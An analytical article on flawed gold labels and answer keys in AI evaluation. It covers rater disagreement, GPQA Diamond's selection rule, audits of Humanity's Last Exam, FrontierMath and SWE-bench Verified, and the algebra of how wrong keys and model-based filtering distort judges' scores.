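A gold set made from the quarter of items on which raters were unanimous would give the yes-or-no judge a score of 0.93, although its average across all items can be no higher than about 0.83. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty. That conclusion is too strong, because the same pattern would appear if the disputed items were ambiguous or if their most common rating had won by a single vote. The researchers also included random continuations and close paraphrases of the human reply as checks. People agreed most on these deliberately obvious cases, so they are probably overrepresented in the unanimous group.

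The way researchers combine human labels can raise a judge's score even if they remove no items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels with those of three human coders. Scoring the models against the coders' majority instead of against each coder raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, by 0.08 on average, with the same texts, instructions and model outputs. Part of that gain is legitimate, because a majority vote removes some of the individual coders' mistakes.

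Researchers often point out that a judge disagrees with people no more than people disagree with one another. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to bad arguments, found a kappa of 0.395 between two annotators and 0.405 to 0.469 between the annotators and the judge. It concludes that most of the error comes from borderline cases rather than a fault in the judge. That may be right, but the comparison used only 30 items. Kappa alone also can't establish it, because kappa and alpha don't separate ambiguous items from unreliable annotators, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes.

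Scoring a judge separately on the items where people agree can reveal faults that an overall agreement score misses. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one annotator labelled 320 responses and another independently labelled 100 of them. They used a four-way label for what happened to a model's claim after a user objected. Kappa was 0.54 between the two people and 0.52 between the judge and the people. By that measure the judge looked about as good as a human annotator, but it matched the people on only 44.9% of the items they had labelled identically. Because the people agreed on these items, disagreement between them can't explain the judge's errors. Merging the four labels into two raised the match to 85.2%, so the judge could usually tell whether the model had kept its claim but could not reliably make the finer distinctions.

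Contested labels can also lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that the problem begins with the form annotators fill in. If an annotator thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable but has to choose one, the form doesn't record that the other was acceptable. People and models may resolve such cases differently, so a judge can disagree with the recorded labels even when it accepts the same range of answers as the annotators.

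Researchers tested five judges on toxic comments from a dataset that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. Annotators who gave that answer were never asked whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values for the share who would have, and the best judge depended on the value. If the share was 20% or less, the judge that best matched the majority labels was also the most consistent with people's decisions to allow or suppress a comment. At 30%, the judge that best matched the majority labels was Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose decisions matched people's on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small's would have matched on 84%.

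### GPQA and hard questions with agreed answers

An agreement rule doesn't have to favour easy items. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists in the same field answered each one. The writer could revise a question after the first specialist's comments. Three people with expertise in other fields then tried each question with full web access. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these non-experts averaged more than 30 minutes per question but answered only 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

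The specialists chose the recorded answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting cases in which they later recognised their own mistake. The remaining 26% is a rough upper limit on the share of faulty questions, if specialists rarely chose a faulty recorded answer by accident. The true share could be much lower, because specialists also make mistakes they don't notice.

The project collected 546 questions, kept 448 in its main set and put 198 in a subset called Diamond. A question entered Diamond if both specialists answered it correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Diamond also includes some questions on which one specialist was right and the other had made a clear mistake.

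A calculation shows how this rule differs from ordinary consensus filtering. Suppose everyone answers independently, and a question is kept only if two specialists answer it correctly and at least two of three non-experts answer it incorrectly.

| Chance that a specialist is right | Chance that a non-expert is right | Chance that the question enters Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2% |
| 90% | 25% | 68% |
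| 60% | 25% | 30% |

Requiring outsiders to fail removes almost all the questions that everyone finds easy. But among questions that outsiders can only guess at, those that specialists find hard are less than half as likely to be kept as those that specialists find easy. Diamond therefore favors questions that are hard for outsiders but easy for specialists. This suits a test of a model's specialist knowledge better than a test of an evaluator whose real work consists of questions that divide specialists.

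The selection also means the original answers can't serve as human scores on Diamond. The two specialists were right on nearly all of its questions because the rule required it. It also lowers the non-experts' scores. If they were only guessing, their accuracy on the selected questions would be about 17%, which is below chance. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives human scores on Diamond of 65% for specialists and 34% for non-experts. Those figures come from the wider collection, so applying them to Diamond is an example of spectrum bias.

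Questions that are hard for outsiders are no longer necessarily hard for models. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the set came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. A builder who wants a gold set to stay hard would have to keep changing which group must fail a question for it to be included.

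### What to do with disputed items

The case for dropping a disputed item is strongest when the item has no right answer. Nobody can say whether an evaluator judged the parachute item correctly, so including it only adds noise to the score. If half of a gold set consisted of such items, the scores of a perfect evaluator and a poor one would be much closer than they should be.

The case against dropping disputed items is that the evaluator will still have to judge such items in use. Gordon and colleagues object that filtering removes the most challenging examples and hides views that users continue to hold. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls attempts to minimise disagreement and "fix" datasets a gross oversimplification, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the material or the context. Both objections are convincing about how people will receive a system,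 but an item without a right answer still can't measure accuracy.

The larger problem with filtering is that it can remove informative items. The headphones item is one of the more informative in the pool because it has an answer that 93 of 100 people accept and tests whether an evaluator can resist a tempting inference. A builder with five labels would see only a three-to-two split and might discard it.

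Keeping the full distribution of labels avoids this loss if each item has enough of them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) scores a model's stated probabilities against the whole distribution of human answers, using measures such as the Brier score. But with five labels per item, the standard error on an even split is 22 percentage points, and reducing it to five points takes 100 labels. Nie and colleagues needed 464,500 labels for fewer than 5,000 items, and labels from specialists cost far more than theirs.

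A distribution of annotators' labels also doesn't show which label is correct. An evaluator that reproduces a 50–50 split on an ambiguous item has described opinion accurately, but on a hard item that misleads 60% of annotators, the same scoring rewards an evaluator for being wrong 60% of the time. Most evaluators eventually have to accept or reject work, and Gordon and colleagues point out that a model could reproduce the distribution perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject.

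Tests that compare a judge directly with a panel of people have the same problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026) compares agreement in an all-human panel with agreement in a panel that includes the judge, instead of using gold labels. On a dataset with known answers, it correctly determined whether the judge was at least as accurate as the average annotator for 44 of 45 combinations of model and prompt. But the annotators on that dataset were right 94% of the time, and the paper advises against using the test when human agreement is very low.

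Putting disputed items in a separate "uncertain" category takes fewer ratings than recording a full distribution and loses less information than deleting them. HLE-Verified, an audit of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, keeps 689 items in such a category. Guerdan and colleagues recommend offering annotators a "maybe" option from the start. In their simulations, judges chosen using one rating per item with that option were about as good as judges chosen using three forced-choice ratings per item.

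The category works only if builders record why each item is in it. An item that needs another expert or source may have a right answer, and should return to the scored set once someone finds that answer. An item with two defensible answers should stay out of the accuracy figure, but it can still test whether an evaluator recognises that the answer is open. For that test, the evaluator must be allowed to answer "uncertain" on every item and be penalised for doing so on settled ones. Otherwise it could avoid hard cases by answering "uncertain", as a fingerprint examiner can by calling them inconclusive.

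## What audits of expert-level answer keys found

When a single specialist writes a question and its answer, a mistake can go unnoticed for years, because few people are qualified to check it and there is no disagreement between annotators to show that something may be wrong. Since 2025, several teams have rechecked the answer keys of the hardest tests for AI models and reported problems with 15% to 42% of the questions, depending on the test and on what they counted as a problem.

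### Chemistry and biology in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in fields from mathematics to the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, released it in January 2025. Reviewers rated the questions before release but did not have to fully verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the recorded answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points). FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions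 that had passed its checks.

FutureHouse's published examples are not equally convincing. One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine may be used after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the key's answer is one hour. FutureHouse found that the one-hour limit in the American pharmacy standard applies to vials and that ampoules should be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. The evidence against the key is weaker for a question about what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The key gives nectar, and FutureHouse could find no record of this but conceded that one might exist.

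Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who created HLE, then ran their own check. A revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and on 15.4% across the whole public set. Phan and colleagues add that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

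By that account, the reviewing rule explains about seven percentage points of the 11-point gap between 18% and 29%. The rest could come from chance or from the choice of questions, since FutureHouse did not look at health separately and left out questions with images.

An invented example shows how much the rule for combining reviews matters. Suppose 15% of questions are faulty and two experts review each question. Each expert notices 70% of the faults and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound questions. If one objection is enough, the reviewers flag about 22% of the questions, including many sound ones. If both must object, they flag about 8% and miss about half the faults. Neither figure matches the true 15%, so the range of 18% to 25% gives only a rough idea of how many of HLE's answers are wrong.

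Phan and colleagues also compare their result with the frequent disagreement among doctors on complex health questions. The comparison is a reasonable defence of the people who wrote the questions, but a weaker defence of the key. If experts reasonably disagree on a question, its entry in the key is still an error, even if the question's writer made no mistake.

### HLE-Verified

The most thorough audit of HLE, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, hired two outside teams of experts, most with master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant fields, to assess each item's question, final answer and written solution separately.

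In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each part of an item was valid, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then compared the evidence and passed an item only if they had positive reason to think the question and answer were correct. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to faulty items, models suggested others, and a final group of experts chose a version or combined several.

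| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Neither the 46% nor the 73% figure is the share of HLE's answers that were wrong, because some revisions changed only the written solution. Those revisions do not affect scores, since graders compare final answers. Zhai and colleagues excluded these items when comparing scores on revised questions but did not report how many there were.

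Their results allow a rough estimate of how many items had a new question or answer. If only some items change, a model's gain on the whole test equals its gain on those items multiplied by their share of the test. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole test and 38.04 on the changed items, which implies a share of 26%. The gains for the other six models imply shares between 24% and 29%. The comparison used text-only questions, but if the same share applies to questions with images, about 650 items had a new question or answer and about 500 had only a new solution.

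Some of the 650 had faulty notation in the question rather than a wrong answer. Such notation made up 95% of the faults the auditors found in computer science questions. But most of the faults in the answers were plain mistakes, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

Some of the corrections are beyond dispute. In one geometry question, the auditors worked out small cases and found that the recorded formula gave wrong values. Other corrections depend more on how the question is read. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what share of the draft will be accepted when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. The auditors changed the answer to all of it, which is correct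 in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well see the original result.

The share of items marked uncertain depended on the auditors as well as on the questions. Among items that failed the first stage, the auditors could not decide whether the recorded answer was right for 3% to 4% in mathematics and in biology and medicine, compared with roughly two-thirds to three-quarters in physics, engineering and the humanities. They attempted repairs only in fields where they thought experts could settle the answer reliably, so a philosophy question could be marked uncertain without anyone having found a fault in it.

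### How HLE scores moved

Models scored about 8 to 11 points higher on the whole test after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had changed. The table compares those items with the rest of the test. Its last column is estimated from the 26% share above.

| Model | Changed items, original version | Changed items, revised version | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|
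| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on the revised items and the rest, and the weaker models did much better on the revised items. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them and only about 24% elsewhere. These results suggest that the errors were not concentrated in the questions that models find hardest, because models should then have done worse on the revised items.

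The uncertain items, which are among "all other items", probably include more wrong keys, but those would have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score as well as Grok's, so they can't explain the pattern. Two explanations fit better. The auditors may have corrected mainly the easier questions, where they could work out the right answer. Or the new answers may favour what current models tend to say, since models took part in both stages. Zhai and colleagues treated model outputs as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, which limits this second effect but doesn't rule it out.

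Their results also suggest how models could help find faults. On questions with a faulty statement, the models' stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the statement was repaired. Models were also badly overconfident on the changed items under the old key, but much less so under the revised one. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. A confident answer that is wrong according to the key is therefore a useful sign of a wrong key, and unusually low confidence may point to a badly worded question.

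### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. Software checks the final answers. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Estimates of how many problems contain errors rose about eightfold in 19 months.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Share of problems with errors |
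|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random sample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Original estimate of 7%, raised as a precaution | 10% |
| May 2026 | Flags from an AI-assisted review | About a third |
| June 2026 | Completed audit | 42% |

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews found error rates similar to those of other major benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) cites the estimated 7% error rate, which included fatal ambiguities in problem statements and faults in the answer key or checking software. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems at the time.

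The early estimate was low even though the sample was random. Random sampling gives reviewers typical problems but doesn't help them notice the errors. If the 42% found in 2026 also applied to the problems reviewed in 2024, the second reviewers caught about one error in eight. They may have caught a larger share, because the set has since grown and the later audit may have counted smaller faults. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

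The later audit began with an AI-assisted review. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, that it believed most of these errors were real, and that a thorough human review would follow. A third of 350 problems is about 117, but the final count was 147, so people or further AI checks must have found at least about 30 of the faulty problems after the announcement.

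Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists what happened to the problems in each part of the set.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 (41%) | 12 (24%) |
| Removed | 5 (2%) | 7 (14%) |
| Corrected or removed | 128 (43%) | 19 (38%) |

The error rate was 38% in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and 43% in the others. With only 50 problems in Tier 4, this difference could easily be due to chance, and Tier 4's true error rate could be several points higher than that of the other tiers. Epoch removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only five of the 128 in the other tiers, a difference much too large to dismiss as chance. Epoch does not give reasons, but research-level problems may be harder to repair, or their right answers harder to establish.

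Several faults had already surfaced because the software marked models' correct answers as wrong. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two such cases from January 2026. In one, the grading software was at fault, and Epoch gave five OpenAI models or settings credit for answers the software had rejected, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, and two of the models solved the problem after Epoch corrected the statement.

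Human readers also missed mistakes in the public sample problems. One problem was misstated, and several models had correctly answered the question as written. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the first public sample contained a nonsensical formula that apparently nobody had reported.

### How FrontierMath scores moved

Before the audit, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the same tiers. These are different models, so the increase reflects both better mathematical ability and a more accurate answer key. Epoch reports that all models' scores rose and that their ranking stayed similar.

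The audit also casts doubt on an earlier interpretation of the scores. In October 2025, Epoch pooled well over 100 runs of various models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%. It estimated that further runs would raise this to 70% at most. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

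The audit later left 57% of the problems in those tiers unchanged. The models probably solved some of the faulty problems, where the error left the recorded answer intact or led them to the same wrong answer, and some sound problems were surely too hard for them. But errors affected far more than 10% of the problems, so many that seemed too hard may instead have had wrong answers in the key.

### What a score of 97.6% implies

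In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the tier now has 43 problems, two of them public, and models are scored on the other 41. GPT-6 Astra therefore matched the answer key on 40. It also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, so each recorded answer has now been reproduced by at least one model.

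This is strong evidence that few errors remain. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing one below 1%. If several of the 41 answers were still wrong, a model that solved those problems correctly would have lost marks on them. Under the original key, which had faults in 38% of the problems, even a perfect solver might have scored little more than 62%.

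The score can't reveal mistakes that the model shares with the key. If a problem statement is ambiguous and the model reads it as the author did, the answers will match even though another reading is equally good. AI also helped with the audit, so the agreement between models and the corrected key is not fully independent. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. This access did not appear to help GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI could not see, but the same may not hold for GPT-6 Astra, a later model. Epoch's log listed no further corrections to the tier as of mid-November 2026.

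### Error rates in easier tests

Tests of school-level skills also have errors in their answer keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned 15 older benchmarks, or random samples of them, to make "platinum" versions on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The table shows their counts for six of the benchmarks.

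| Benchmark | Task | Items with errors |
|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | One-step arithmetic | 9 of 159 (6%) |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic problems | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 27 of 300 (9%) |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | Multiple choice | 2 of 270 (1%) |
| TabFact | Checking statements against a table | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions about a short text | 90 of 250 (36%) |

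The paper's text gives lower rates for GSM8K (5%) and the reading tests (up to 30%) than these counts. Either way, the hardest of the mathematics sets had the fewest errors. SQuAD 2.0, which is easy for a competent reader, had nearly as many errors as FrontierMath. Many of its questions have acceptable answers that are missing from the key, and some of its deliberately unanswerable questions make no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

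The high-school questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues had people recheck thousands of its questions to create a cleaned set called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. The rate in virology was 57%, so the error rate can depend far more on the subject than on the level of the test.

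Gemini 3.1 Pro's top score of 95.45% on GPQA Diamond means it matched the key on 189 of the 198 questions, so its answers conflict with at most nine recorded answers, or 4.5%. This is a tighter limit on errors in the key than the 26% that specialists' answers suggested for the wider collection, but it is less secure than the limit for FrontierMath's Tier 4. The questions have been public since 2023, so the model may have learned the recorded answers, and with only four options it can also match a wrong recorded answer by chance.

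### Whether error rates rise with difficulty

Among these tests, the harder ones tend to have higher error rates. The rate is between 1% and 10% in the school mathematics sets, about 26% in HLE if every change to a question or answer counts, and 42% in FrontierMath. Some increase is plausible because fewer people can check a research-level problem, but its size is unknown because some audits were more thorough than others. The estimate for FrontierMath rose from 5% to 42% while the problems remained about as difficult, and that rise is larger than the difference between GSM8K and FrontierMath.

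If the 4.5% limit on GPQA Diamond's error rate is even roughly right, hard questions can have reliable keys. Diamond's questions are much harder than GSM8K's, yet its error rate seems to be no higher. For a question to be included, two specialists usually had to choose the recorded answer, which is a much stricter check than HLE's reviewers had to make.

Within a single test, where the same auditors used the same method, there is no evidence yet that errors become more common as questions get harder. FrontierMath's Tier 4 had about the same error rate as the lower tiers, and GPT-6 Astra's score makes it unlikely that the audit missed many errors there. In HLE, the items with a revised question or answer were no harder for models than the rest. The audit of Omni-MATH did not break down its results by difficulty. The one clear difference is that Epoch removed a far larger share of the faulty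 problems in its hardest tier than in the lower tiers.

### Errors that models can't see

The HLE result is weaker evidence than the FrontierMath one, because AI-assisted audits are best at finding errors in questions that models can answer. A mismatch between a model's answer and the key suggests an error in the key only if the model can solve the problem. Otherwise, the model's answer is as likely to differ from a correct key as from a wrong one.

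Suppose a test has an easier half and a harder half, and 30% of the answer keys are wrong in each. Models can solve 80% of the easier questions and 30% of the harder ones, and auditors find only the errors in questions that models can solve. The auditors will report an error rate of 24% in the easier half and 9% in the harder half. Errors will seem rarer in the harder half, and the corrected questions will be easier for models than the rest, as they were in HLE.

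Real audits do better than this because human experts also examine the items. But when Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath in 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the key was almost no evidence of an error in the key. By the spring of 2026, the best models matched the original key on half of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and a confident answer that conflicted with the key had become a good reason to recheck the problem.

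On easy tests, Vendrow and colleagues' method misses errors that models share with the question writers, because it never examines a question on which every model agrees with the key. They therefore describe their error counts as a lower bound. On hard tests, the method loses its main advantage, saving labour. Even the best model in Zhai and colleagues' comparison disagreed with the original HLE key on about 60% of the questions, so experts would have to inspect most of the test by hand.

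## Why wrong keys collect among the hardest items and how they distort evaluator scores

Builders of hard tests often keep only the questions that current AI models get wrong. This filter removes easy questions, but it keeps almost every question with a wrong key, because a model that solves such a question correctly won't match the recorded answer. Even if question writers rarely make mistakes, questions with wrong keys can make up a large share of the final set.

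### What a filter against models lets through

Suppose authors submit 10,000 questions, of which 3% have wrong keys. Models match 85% of the right keys and 5% of the wrong ones, and the builder keeps only the questions the models miss. This leaves 1,455 of the 9,700 questions with right keys and 285 of the 300 with wrong keys. Wrong keys then make up 285/1,740, or about 16%, of the kept set.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If e<sub>0</sub> is the share of wrong keys among the submitted questions, and models match a share m<sub>R</sub> of right keys and m<sub>W</sub> of wrong ones, then

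P(wrong key | models miss) = e<sub>0</sub>(1 − m<sub>W</sub>) / [e<sub>0</sub>(1 − m<sub>W</sub>) + (1 − e<sub>0</sub>)(1 − m<sub>R</sub>)]

A miss works like a positive result on a diagnostic test for wrong keys. In the example, the test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, so a miss multiplies the odds of a wrong key by 0.95/0.15, or about 6.3.

The effect becomes stronger as models improve, because fewer questions with right keys pass the filter.

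| Right keys that models match | Questions kept, of 10,000 | Wrong keys among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,135 | 6% |
| 85% | 1,740 | 16% |
| 95% | 770 | 37% |
| 98% | 479 | 59% |

The share of wrong keys that models match matters much less. If it were 20% instead of 5%, wrong keys would still make up 14% of the kept set in the second row.

Filtering with several models also strengthens the effect. Suppose five models each match 50% of right keys and 5% of wrong ones, independently. All five will miss 3% of the questions with right keys and 77% of those with wrong keys. If the filter keeps only the questions that every model misses, wrong keys make up 43% of the kept set, compared with 6% when it uses one such model. Real models tend to solve the same questions, so the true figure would be lower.

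A filter that keeps a fraction K of the questions can multiply the share of wrong keys by at most 1/K.

A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong will keep easy questions with wrong keys, which look hard because correct answers to them are marked wrong. Questions with right keys stay in only if models can't solve them. Once auditors correct the wrong keys, those questions should be easier for models than the rest. The weaker models in Zhai and colleagues' audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) showed this pattern. The filter alone could explain it, but the auditors may also have tended to correct easier questions or to favour models' answers.

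### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

HLE used such a filter. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions for it, and each question first went to several leading models. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right (Phan et al.), presumably to allow for guessing.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, reports that the organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts and that about 13,000 questions passed. It describes the low scores of the first models tested as "partially by design".

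The filter kept about 19% of attempts, so it could have multiplied the share of wrong keys by up to 5.4. If models matched 5% of wrong keys, an error rate of 3% to 5% before filtering could have produced the 15% to 26% that later audits found. This calculation treats every attempt as a separate question, although authors could rework a question and try again. It also assumes that later reviewers removed no errors; if they removed some, the original rate must have been higher.

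HLE's question authors had a strong incentive to write questions that models failed. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. Normally, if a capable solver disagrees with the key, the author has a reason to check it again. But HLE accepted questions only if models disagreed with the key, so an honest author with a wrong answer could easily take the disagreement as a sign of success.

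The human review was too short to catch most such mistakes. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in their fields. A review was meant to take three to five minutes, and reviewers were not expected to fully check solutions that needed longer. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final questions in a second round. The process reduced the 13,000 questions to 6,000 candidates, then to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

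In the example with 10,000 questions, reviewers would have to catch 84% of the wrong keys without discarding any sound questions to bring the error rate back down to 3%. If they caught half, wrong keys would still make up about 9% of the set.

### Coding tasks that a model keeps failing

A similar concentration of faults appeared in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in open-source software. Automated tests serve as the answer key, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Three software engineers had reviewed each task before release to remove faulty ones.

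For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

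The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Those faulty tasks, about 82 in total, would make up 16% of the full set even if all the others were sound. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the full set was invalid, so the two reviews probably differed in standards or thoroughness.

OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved consistently, so its figures don't show how much more common faults are among the hard ones. Some of the consistently solved tasks may look easy only because their tests are too lenient and accept incorrect solutions. An audit of failures will find keys that reject correct work but miss keys that accept incorrect work.

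### Other reasons for errors in hard questions

Filtering out problems that models can solve can't explain every high error rate. When FrontierMath came out, models could solve so few of its problems that removing those problems would hardly have changed the share with errors.

Wrong keys probably collect among the hardest items partly because few people can check the answers. A sample HLE question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird's tail. A reviewer with a doctorate in biology would probably have to find a specialist or dissect a hummingbird to check the answer.

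Hard problems also tend to have long solutions, which give the author more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that changes the answer, a ten-step solution will be wrong about 10% of the time and a 50-step solution about 39% of the time. Checking takes longer too. Epoch AI says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve, and the hardest take several days.

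Some questions are hard because they contain a trap, and the question's author can fall into it too. One HLE question asked for the lowest cost, in disk reads and writes, of combining two database tables "without materialization" (without storing intermediate results). The recorded solution counted only the pages that remained after filtering the tables, which seems to assume that the filtered tables had been stored. Zhai and colleagues corrected the answer to 465. Under the original key, a judge that applied the condition and accepted 465 would have been marked wrong.

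Other answers go out of date. Phan and colleagues note that questions about law need to specify a date. Another sample question asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 end in a consonant, according to the latest research on a medieval tradition of pronouncing Hebrew. New research could change the answer even if nobody made a mistake when writing the question.

These causes are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. They should also make errors more common among the harder questions within a single test, but the audits so far have not found this.

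### How wrong keys change an evaluator's score

A gold set for evaluators records whether each answer is correct. Suppose a share e of these recorded verdicts are wrong, and an evaluator with accuracy a is equally likely to be right whether or not the recorded verdict is. The evaluator then matches the key in two situations, when both are right and when both are wrong. Because there are only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts always agree. The measured agreement is therefore

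A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 30% of the recorded verdicts are wrong, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time will score 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.66. An evaluator that is right 60% of the time will score 0.54, and a perfect one will score only 0.70.

Errors of this kind lower the score of any evaluator that is better than chance, and they lower the best scores most. They also multiply the difference between two evaluators' scores by 1 − 2e, so the true difference of 30 points here shrinks to 12. If each evaluator judged a separate sample, a developer would need about nine times as many items to detect the difference with the same confidence.

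A wrong key produces a wrong verdict only if the model gives either the right answer or the same wrong answer as the key. If the key is 12, the right answer is 15, and a model answers 20, the recorded verdict of "incorrect" is still right.

Wrong keys therefore mark more correct answers as wrong than wrong answers as correct. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, the key is wrong for 30% of the questions, and one in ten of the wrong answers to those questions matches the key. The key will then record 150 correct answers as wrong, but only 15 wrong answers as correct. An evaluator that actually catches 90% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones will appear to catch only 71% of wrong answers and accept 87% of correct ones. It will look too lenient, and making it stricter in response would cause it to reject more correct answers.

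### When the evaluator shares the key's mistakes

The agreement formula assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If s is the share of wrong recorded verdicts that the evaluator repeats, then

measured accuracy − true accuracy = e(2s − 1)

An evaluator therefore scores too high if it repeats more than half of the key's mistakes, and too low if it repeats fewer than half. The table shows three evaluators that are right on 90% of the items whose recorded verdicts are correct, in a gold set where 30% of the recorded verdicts are wrong.

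| Share of the key's mistakes repeated | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 90% |
| 50% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% |

The gold set ranks these evaluators in exactly the wrong order. The formula also shows that a high score on a faulty key isn't reassuring, because when 30% of the key's verdicts are wrong, an evaluator can score more than 70% only by repeating some of its mistakes.

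How often evaluators share the key's mistakes depends partly on how the builder selected the items. A filter that removes questions models find easy also removes those on which the models give the same wrong answer as the author, because the key marks that answer correct. Most of the remaining errors should be ones that those models don't share. This is consistent with HLE, where models seldom matched the original key on the items that auditors later changed. Consensus filtering has the opposite effect, because labels that are unanimous but wrong often reflect common misconceptions, and an evaluator with the same misconceptions will get credit for them.

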